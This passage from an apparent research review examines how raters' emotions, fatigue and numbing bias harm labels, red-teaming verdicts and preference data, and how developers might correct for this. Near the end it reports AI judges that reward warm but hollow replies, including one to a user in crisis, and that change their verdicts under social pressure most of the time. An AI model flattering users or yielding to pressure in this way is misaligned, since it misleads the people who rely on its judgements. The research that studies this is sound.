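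This could mean that disgust inflates harm ratings, or only that annotators who gave high ratings were applying the task's categories. The task asked them to flag sexual images, and the prompt words that most often led to Purity comments included "nudity", "naked" and "sexual". The words linked to Care included "knife" and "explosion", which suggest violence, another category on the form. As in PluriHarms, upsetting content and harmful content mostly overlap. Experiments that induced disgust from an unrelated source found at most a very small effect on moral judgement.

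The two harm scores offer a better test of whether annotators relied on their own reactions.

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |

The two columns differ because every group expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. Annotators were therefore also thinking about people unlike themselves.

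Annotators may have overestimated the harm to others. Men rated the harm to themselves at 0.77 on average and women at 0.98, so the average across all annotators must lie between those figures, yet every group rated harm to others at 1.04 or more. Annotators therefore expected others to find the images more harmful than their fellow annotators did. They may have had children or trauma survivors in mind, since the question didn't specify who the others were. If they meant ordinary adults, they were too cautious, and a developer who asks raters to protect an unspecified public may get false alarms that have little to do with the raters' own fear.

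### Mood and temperament in hate-speech labels

One crowdworker told Hettiachchi and colleagues that irritation could make him more lenient, and that something he had read that day might also change his answers. Another used other people's discomfort as his test, asking "if it makes somebody uncomfortable, why do it?", and when in doubt he preferred to label a tweet as hate speech. A third had to leave her computer every half hour or so when labelling hate speech, because the work exhausted her even when she felt detached. These are self-reports, and nobody checked the workers' labels against their moods.

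Hettiachchi and colleagues also gave 109 other workers who labelled tweets personality questionnaires that measured, among other traits, neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious or upset. If anxious raters see more danger, workers high in neuroticism should label more tweets as hate speech. The correlation was only .12, which could easily be chance, when workers chose between "hate speech" and "not hate speech", and .28 when they chose between five kinds of hate speech and "not hate speech".

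Carelessness could explain the larger figure. Someone who clicks at random will label half the tweets as hate speech when there are two options, but five-sixths when there are six. Conscientious workers labelled far fewer tweets as hate speech in the six-option task (a correlation of −.48), which suggests that careless clicking added to the count. The result is therefore only weak evidence for what the clinical research predicts, though it is in the predicted direction.

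Labels can also shift for reasons unrelated to mood. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators found hate speech in 46.6 per cent of tweets when that question came first, and in 39.3 per cent when a question about offensive language came first. If labels drift by a few points after a distressing week, a developer should check whether the form has changed before blaming the raters' feelings.

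### What the work does to red-teamers

For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI models, and interviewed 22. Some described guilt and intrusive thoughts outside working hours, and others described moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values. Red-teamers could feel worse about themselves the better they were at making a model produce harmful output.

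These symptoms were not typical, however. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts averaged 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale, which Zhang and colleagues describe as rare, and average sleep quality was between fair and good. Pendse and colleagues cite Zhang's study for several of the symptoms they list, but don't mention that the intrusive thoughts were rare. But people who worked with such content for longer stretches slept worse (r = .43). Only nine of those surveyed were red-teamers, and they were typically exposed for 15 hours a week, while most of the sample did 30 to 40. The researchers recruited through companies and referrals, so they probably missed people who had already quit because of the work.

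Annotators who only read toxic text also report some strain. In the well-being survey in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 62 per cent said at least once that the task affected them more than similar work without toxic language.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 participants' feelings before and after a red-teaming session. The participants had studied at South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, whose graduates are often stereotyped as less able. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express this stereotype and judged whether its responses were harmful.

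Distress rose on average by 1.08 standard deviations of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 86 per cent of participants would have ended the session more distressed than they started. Negative feelings rose by a similar amount. Participants also became more conscious of stigma (0.71) and thought less well of their group's standing (0.47), but their own self-esteem did not change significantly.

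Kim and colleagues had no comparison group doing equally demanding work on a neutral topic, so some of the distress may have come from effort, which participants rated at 8.4 out of 10. They also stopped measuring when the session ended, so the study doesn't show whether the distress lasted. But they had excluded seven applicants with signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness, and a less carefully screened group might have reacted more strongly.

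### What red-teamers do with their discomfort

Distress harms red-teamers whether or not it changes their verdicts. Researchers have documented this harm but have barely studied the effect on verdicts. Gillespie and colleagues call for research into how red-teamers reach their judgements.

The interviews by Kim and colleagues come closest to such research. The red-teamers they interviewed found it hard to keep their feelings out of the assessment, but tried to discount them, recognising that discomfort did not prove a response harmful. Many made themselves classify data-based arguments as safe although the arguments upset them. One felt "overpowered by logic".

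Participants may have discounted their discomfort too much. Kim and colleagues point out that a stereotype can do harm even when the facts behind it are accurate, because repetition reinforces a group's low standing. Participants marked 27 passages as harmful because the chatbot presented real inequality as a given instead of criticising it. Similar material therefore received opposite verdicts, which suggests that the instructions didn't make clear whether an accurate but demeaning answer breaks the rule. Without a clear rule, nobody can tell whether ignoring the discomfort made the verdicts better or worse.

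Many participants also judged a response more harmful when it sounded like a real person. A lifelike insult may upset participants more, but it may also hurt a user more, so the harsher verdict isn't necessarily a mistake.

Kim and colleagues do not report whether participants who became more distressed judged more responses harmful. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, since people who got nastier responses had more reason both to be upset and to call them harmful. Having calm outsiders judge the same transcripts would help.

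Red-teamers' desire to succeed may also bias their verdicts. Participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful, meaning the chatbot had produced a harmful response. One participant was hurt by what the chatbot wrote but proud of having achieved the goal. Red-teamers who judge their own sessions therefore have a reason to find harm even when the output doesn't distress them.

### Raters from the group under attack

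Kim and colleagues cite earlier evidence that members of a targeted group rate the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders do. The original finding, from *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), is narrower. In that Google DeepMind study, red-teamers tried to make a model produce hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race or gender. Other people, from inside or outside the targeted group, then judged whether the model had broken the rule against such content.

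Insiders found a violation in 45 per cent of cases. For outsiders, the paper's text gives 30 per cent and its table gives 39, but the table also lists their rate as 41 per cent for both hate speech and stereotypes. A combined rate can't be lower than both of its parts, so the real gap is probably about 4 points, not 15. The combined difference was statistically significant. When the researchers analysed the two categories separately, the difference was significant for hate speech (50 against 41 per cent) but not for stereotypes. Only 17 per cent of the conversations had raters from both groups, so the groups mostly judged different conversations.

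Insiders may feel an insult more keenly, but they may also understand it better. Weidinger and colleagues read a sample of the raters' explanations and found that insiders objected more often to indirect allusions and to "positive" stereotypes. Spotting an allusion takes knowledge, and nobody recorded how the raters felt.

Members of a targeted group are also sometimes more lenient than other raters. In the image study, one prompt included a racial slur against Black people. Every Black annotator judged the resulting image safe, while everyone else judged it unsafe. The gap between women's and men's scores barely changed when Wang and colleagues removed the 350 images about sex or gender. If women had reacted more strongly only because the images were about them, the gap should have shrunk.

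### Calm prose and numbed raters

A rater who judges by feeling can pass a dangerous output as well as flag a harmless one. Suppose a rater flags any output that causes them distress of at least 50 on a 100-point scale. The table gives invented distress scores for four outputs. A bad day adds 20 points to each score, and months of exposure cut each score in half.

| Output | Harmful? | Fresh rater | After a bad day | After months of exposure |
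|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat of violence against the user | Yes | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| An accurate account of an amputation | No | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| A sad poem about a dead dog | No | 35 | 55 | 18 |
| A polite note with the wrong dose of a child's medicine | Yes | 10 | 30 | 5 |

The fresh rater catches the threat but also wrongly flags the amputation. After a bad day, the rater wrongly flags the poem too, as research on anxious patients predicts. After months of exposure, the rater flags nothing. In all three cases, the rater misses the note with the wrong dose. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the note disturbs the rater least in every column. Any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag everything else.

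Someone who knows the correct dose would spot the mistake without feeling anything. Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals judge conversations that tested medical rules, which guards against missing such mistakes better than choosing more sensitive raters would.

Their study also suggests that some raters may have been falsely reassured. In the sample they read, outsiders who judged a conversation acceptable seemed more likely than insiders to mention that the model had refused or added a disclaimer. That is a good reason if the model kept refusing, but in some conversations it followed the rule at first and broke it later. A rater reassured by the early refusal might read the rest less carefully. The red-teamers in Korea who passed arguments full of statistics may have made a related mistake, but they still felt uneasy when they did. No study here shows that feeling calm led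 raters to pass a dangerous output.

Evidence of numbing is also thin. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud" one's judgement. Another felt both hardened and hypersensitive, so exposure may not shift even one person's verdicts in a consistent direction. Becoming hardened might also improve some verdicts, since a rater who no longer winces at an amputation will stop flagging it. Numbness makes verdicts worse only to the extent that they depended on the feeling, because a rater who follows a written rule can still recognise a threat without being upset by it.

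Labels that change over time don't prove numbing either. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, most consistently for two of the three, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. The paper treats long runs as a sign of "autopilot", in which a tired annotator repeats a label without thinking. A change in the mix of texts could also lengthen the runs. Three equally common labels in random order produce an average run of 1.5. If one label makes up 60 per cent and the others 20 per cent each, the average is 1.8, even if the annotator reads every text carefully.

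A workforce can also become less sensitive without any individual rater changing. Annotators in *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) found toxic content distressing and were willing to spend less time on it. If the most distressed raters label the fewest items or leave, a growing share of the verdicts will come from the raters least bothered by the material.

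## Whether the inference can be corrected

People who treat feelings as proof could judge more accurately if they had fewer misleading feelings or gave those feelings less weight. Clinical studies suggest that people can have fewer misleading feelings without giving them less weight.

### Therapy and training

For *Does emotional reasoning change during cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety?*, Berle, Moulds and colleagues gave a version of the lift task to 36 patients at an Australian anxiety clinic. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to look for objective evidence for their beliefs, so the researchers expected emotional reasoning to fall along with anxiety. Twenty-five patients repeated the task after an average of about eight sessions. Their scores on a 63-point anxiety questionnaire dropped from 23.2 to 12.2, but their emotional-reasoning score for danger went from 18.1 to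 19.2. Of the six emotional-reasoning scores, only the one for incompetence fell significantly, from 11.5 to 3.9.

Patients may therefore feel anxious less often but still take anxiety as a sign of danger when it comes. But the evidence for this is weak. Twenty-five people are too few to reveal a moderate change, and many remembered the stories from the first session. The study had no control group, so it can't show that therapy caused the drop in symptoms. The therapists chose the content for each patient and didn't record whether they discussed emotional reasoning. Paredes-Mealla and colleagues gave the study 6 out of 12 for quality.

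In 2013, Lommen and her colleagues targeted the inference directly. They recruited students who feared spiders and scored above average on emotional reasoning, and analysed results from 58 of them. Each student spent half an hour completing 60 stories with missing endings. In one story, you are in a car with a friend who has just got his licence, has drunk five beers and is speeding. You are either sweating and holding on tight or happily thinking about the party you just left. The student chose whether the car crashed or got home, and had to try again if the choice was wrong.

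In the experimental group, the right ending depended on the facts, so the drunk driver crashed no matter how the passenger felt. In the control group, the right ending depended on the passenger's feelings, so the nervous passenger crashed even with a careful driver. Emotional-reasoning scores then fell by 12.65 millimetres on the 100-millimetre scale in the experimental group and by 0.15 millimetres in the control group.

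Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because people chosen for high scores tend to score lower the next time. The control group's scores should have fallen for the same reason, but the feedback it received rewarded emotional reasoning and may have cancelled the fall. A third group with no training would have helped show how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

Next, the students faced a young tarantula in a closed jar. The experimental group rated it as less dangerous (20.5 against 32.5), but only after the researchers adjusted for how afraid each student felt. The experimental group was more afraid, and without the adjustment the ratings did not differ significantly (24.3 against 28.5). Lommen and her colleagues conclude that the experimental group relied less on their fear, which is plausible, but they had not measured the students' reaction to the spider before the training.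 The two groups pulled the jar equally close. Paredes-Mealla and colleagues scored this study 6 out of 14, partly because the paper did not describe the groups as randomised.

### Practice items with known answers

The closest equivalent for raters is practice on outputs whose correct label the developer knows. Developers already do something similar for quality control. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), annotators completed a tutorial and then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had annotated. After every batch, the researchers checked how well each annotator agreed with the others and how long they spent per story, and graded the work of outliers by hand. They had other annotators redo about 360 responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for labels that drift over time.

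These checks catch careless or confused annotators. Whether they also reduce emotional reasoning depends on the items. Suppose a practice set has 20 harmful and 20 harmless outputs, and 18 of the harmful ones are upsetting but only 2 of the harmless ones are. A rater who flags whatever upsets them gets 36 out of 40 right and learns from the feedback to trust the feeling, much as Lommen's control group did. If half of each kind are upsetting, the same rater gets 20 right, no better than guessing. The practice set therefore needs plenty of accurate but disturbing answers and kind answers that contain mistakes.

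Nobody appears to have tested such a set on raters. Raters might also learn to handle the practice items without changing how they judge real ones, since Lommen's students improved on new stories but went no closer to the spider.

### Where there is no answer key

Feedback can correct raters only if the developer knows the right answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes projects that use labels as evidence about some fact. In one, Google DeepMind researchers asked annotators whether an answer broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice", which an expert can usually settle. But many preference questions have no single right answer, because some users want detail that others find tedious.

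A developer could mark raters against the majority instead. A rater who dislikes a gushing reply would then learn to choose it whenever most others do, so the training would spread a shared bias. An expert's answers can be biased too. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared AI judges with a psychologist who acknowledged that his medical background made him lenient about advice that didn't name a dose.

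Even with a good answer key, developers shouldn't train raters to ignore their feelings altogether. In Lommen's stories, the facts on the screen always determined the ending, so ignoring the feeling did no harm. But a rater's instructions can't list every fault, and unease may be the first sign of one they leave out, as it apparently was for some of OpenAI's testers in April 2025.

### A form with two fields

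A developer could instead record the feeling separately, using a form with one field for the rater's reaction and another for the verdict and a supporting fact.

Suppose a user who takes insulin asks a chatbot to help her plan a three-day fast. The reply praises her discipline and gives her a cheerful schedule of water and salt, but omits any mention of insulin, which can lower her blood sugar dangerously when she isn't eating. Four raters might fill in the form as follows.

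| Reaction | Verdict and reason | How an auditor could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Uneasy | Harmful: "It ignores her insulin." | The fact supports the verdict, whatever the rater felt. If the reason were only "this is creepy", the verdict would need a second opinion. |
| Uneasy | Acceptable: "The rules don't forbid fasting plans." | The rater followed the rules, but the unease may point to a gap in them. The auditor should read this reply closely. |
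| Calm | Harmful: "It ignores her insulin." | The rater found a fault that caused no alarm. The auditor can look for the same fault in other pleasant replies. |
| Calm | Acceptable: "Friendly and detailed." | The reason doesn't address safety, and the friendly tone may have reassured the rater. The auditor should check a random sample of such forms. |

Recording the feeling helps most in the second row. To use invented numbers, suppose raters pass 1,000 replies but feel uneasy about 100 of them, and that 8 of those 100 have a serious fault, compared with 9 of the other 900. An auditor with time to read 100 replies would find 8 faults by reading the uneasy ones, but fewer than 2 on average by picking at random. A developer could measure the real rates by auditing some replies that made raters uneasy and some that didn't, which would also show how often each rater's unease is a false alarm.

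The form could backfire, because asking about a feeling may make it more prominent and lead raters to rely on it more. If raters give their verdict first, this is avoided, but they may then report whichever feeling fits the verdict. A developer could randomise the order and compare the labels. Raters may also hide distress if they think they will lose work by admitting it.

### Asking for a fact

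Asking raters to give a reason on the form borrows the therapist's question, "What is the evidence?" *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) suggests that telling raters what to look for can also help. Its annotators judged whether AI answers were correct. After the researchers told them to look for omissions as well as errors, and to focus on major ones, the rate of unanimous agreement among three annotators rose from 61 to 75 per cent. However, annotators can agree and still be wrong, and the experiment didn't measure their feelings.

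People can also invent reasons for a choice after making it. When Wu secretly swapped the replies, participants who missed the swap justified the reply they had not chosen, in explanations as long as their genuine ones and that took as long to write. Wu also cites an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position.

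Wu recommends that raters commit to explicit criteria before they choose. A developer could also require raters to give a reason that someone else can check, such as a quoted sentence or a named omission ("it ignores her insulin"), rather than a feeling ("it feels more helpful"). But a strict requirement would silence a rater who senses a fault and can't yet name it. The form should allow "I can't say why", and the developer could send those replies to a second reader.

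### Naming an outside cause

Therapists can also teach people to doubt the feeling itself. Lommen and her colleagues suggest comparing it to a smoke alarm so sensitive that it goes off when the kettle boils, but they did not test this advice.

A short message could remind raters that the previous transcript may have lowered their mood. The main evidence that this would help is the small weather experiment, but a similar reminder about anxiety did not help people who were usually anxious. Even if the message works, it can't help with integral feelings, which come from the output being rated, such as hurt at a curt reply.

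The reminder might also make raters dismiss justified unease. A developer could test this by showing it to a random half of the red-teamers and having everyone judge the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs. If false alarms fell from 20 to 12 with the reminder and red-teamers still caught 80 harmful outputs, the reminder would have improved their judgement. If they also caught fewer harmful outputs, it might only have made them more lenient.

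### Breaks and rotation

Breaks, counselling and limits on exposure aim to reduce distress, not to change what raters infer from it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that such support may improve labels as well as protect workers. They have no data on this, and datasets usually omit the records needed to test it, such as raters' breaks, workload and earlier assignments.

If raters resemble Berle's patients, better conditions would make distress rarer without making raters less inclined to treat it as evidence. Labels would still improve because distress would bias fewer of them. Rotation could make labels worse if a red-teamer moves straight from abuse transcripts to ordinary preference labelling in the same mood. Schwarz and Clore's theory also implies that a mood may influence judgement more once people stop thinking about its source, so a short break might not help. Developers have good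 reason to protect raters' health regardless, but they should check the labels before claiming that the protection also improves the data.

### Repeated and reworded items

In the lift task, the facts stay fixed while feelings change. Developers can approximate this by giving raters the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items across sessions, rewording some and randomising the order of the answers. Repeats can reveal raters who have no settled view, rewording can reveal those who respond to surface cues, and random ordering can reveal those who habitually pick the first answer.

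Repeated judgments don't detect a feeling that returns every time, but they would reveal more about feelings if the developer controlled what raters saw before each one. Suppose raters judge 200 pairs of replies twice, once after a dull item and once after a distressing one, with the order reversed for half the pairs, and 30 per cent of their choices change. If distress makes raters choose the comforting reply 15 percentage points more often, the effect is about four times the typical sampling error and easy to detect. A 3-point effect would need about 3,000 pairs to reach three times the error.

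Ghafouri and colleagues accept that repeating everything would cost too much, and suggest repeating only small subsets. A small subset might be informative in the PRISM data, where the same person's scores for nearly identical prompts and answers differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. Nobody yet knows how much checking is enough, or whether filtering labels this way produces a better reward model.

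### Watching how raters read

Lommen's students rated the spider, and the researchers also measured how close they pulled it. A comparable measure for raters is what they read before choosing. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded this in *Tracing How Annotators Think* by blurring the text of 1,000 preference pairs, so annotators had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three people judged each pair.

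The annotators often stopped before the end of a reply, especially the one they rejected. They skipped an average of 22 words in rejected replies and 16 in chosen ones. A rater who likes a warm opening, or dislikes a brusque one, may therefore never reach the sentence that should determine their choice. De Langis and colleagues suggest adding comprehension questions about the later parts of both replies.

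Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two replies was more common among those who disagreed. De Langis and colleagues propose flagging people who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure, but by their own results, going back and forth is the better warning sign. Annotators mostly went back to the reply they were about to choose. They may have been checking it for errors or looking for reasons to keep it, and the mouse data don't show which.

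The study didn't measure emotion, and people who read the same way may agree because they share a bias. Tracking can show that a rater never saw the relevant sentence, but not that a rater who saw it used it. Tracking also slows the work, which some annotators in a pilot study disliked.

### Modelling the disagreement

A developer can also leave the raters alone and correct their labels statistically. One method resembles Arena's adjustment for style, but with a separate term for each rater:

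$$P_a(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + b_a\,(w_A - w_B)\big)$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ measure the warmth of the two answers, and $b_a$ is how strongly warmth attracts rater $a$. The developer can estimate $b_a$ for each rater to stop a few people with an unusual taste for warmth from distorting the scores.

This method can't remove an attraction that all raters share. Suppose three raters' attraction to warmth adds 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 points to an answer's rating for each unit of warmth. Their labels would be the same if those values were −0.1, 0 and 0.1 and each unit of warmth really made an answer 0.3 points better. The labels show only how the raters differ, so to isolate the shared part the developer needs outside information, such as known answers or labels from the same people in different moods. Even then, someone has to decide whether liking warmth is a bias at all, which depends on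 the question.

Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, may also fail to show whether any of these corrections worked. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in a training set and measured how often the reward model still predicted the better answer. With 10 per cent of labels reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But in the smaller of two models, reversing about 16 per cent halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers. Reversing labels on close pairs did much more damage than reversing the same number on clear ones. Feelings probably also affect labels most on close pairs, so developers should test corrections on those pairs.

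### AI judges

Replacing human raters with a language model removes the effects of bad days and fatigue. But a model trained on human preferences may have learned to favour what pleases people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that it may pass this tendency on to the models it helps to train.

Keeman and Keeman had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 3,000 AI messages from mental-health, companion and coaching conversations. The judges agreed least about empathy, with an alpha of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The written instructions capped the empathy score at 3 out of 5 for performative validation. Yet in the cases where the judges differed most from a psychologist, they gave warm but hollow replies a 4 or 5, while the psychologist gave them a 1 or 2.

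In one conversation, a user was holding blades. The chatbot stayed warm but didn't direct the user to any help or involve the parent who was present. Gemini gave the reply full marks for empathy and crisis handling, while the psychologist gave it 0 for empathy.

Keeman and Keeman attribute this to training that rewards warmth, but they didn't test that explanation. Their averages also suggest that the problem varies by model. Gemini's empathy scores were 0.59 points higher than the psychologist's and GPT's were 0.28 higher, but Claude's were 0.25 lower. These comparisons all rely on one psychologist, who helped design the test.

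Averaging several judges helps only if their errors differ. On the roughly 11 replies in which the psychologist graded crisis handling, Gemini's scores were 1.89 points higher than his, and the other two judges' scores were slightly lower than his. The average of the three was still 0.26 points too generous. When all the judges mistake warmth for empathy, adding another judge with the same training won't correct the error, just as adding human raters doesn't remove the effect of a feeling they share.

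A model can also change its verdict to please someone. Wu told 15 AI judges, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted the false claim. But when Wu correctly named a judge's choice and then pressed it to change its mind, the judges typically gave in about 91 per cent of the time. Automated labelling doesn't usually include such pressure, so this matters mainly when someone can challenge the judge or when the text being judged includes a plea for a good score.

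AI judges did better when the question was narrower. Keeman and Keeman also asked them a yes-or-no question about whether a message involved a crisis that a person should look at, regardless of how well the chatbot had responded. Agreement was high (alpha 0.80), but it was almost as high for the graded score on crisis handling (0.77), so the yes-or-no format may not be the reason. Keeman and Keeman stress that the answer errs towards false alarms, like a smoke alarm. But the psychologist saw a crisis in only about 12 of the 173 messages used for comparison, and each judge missed two or three of those.
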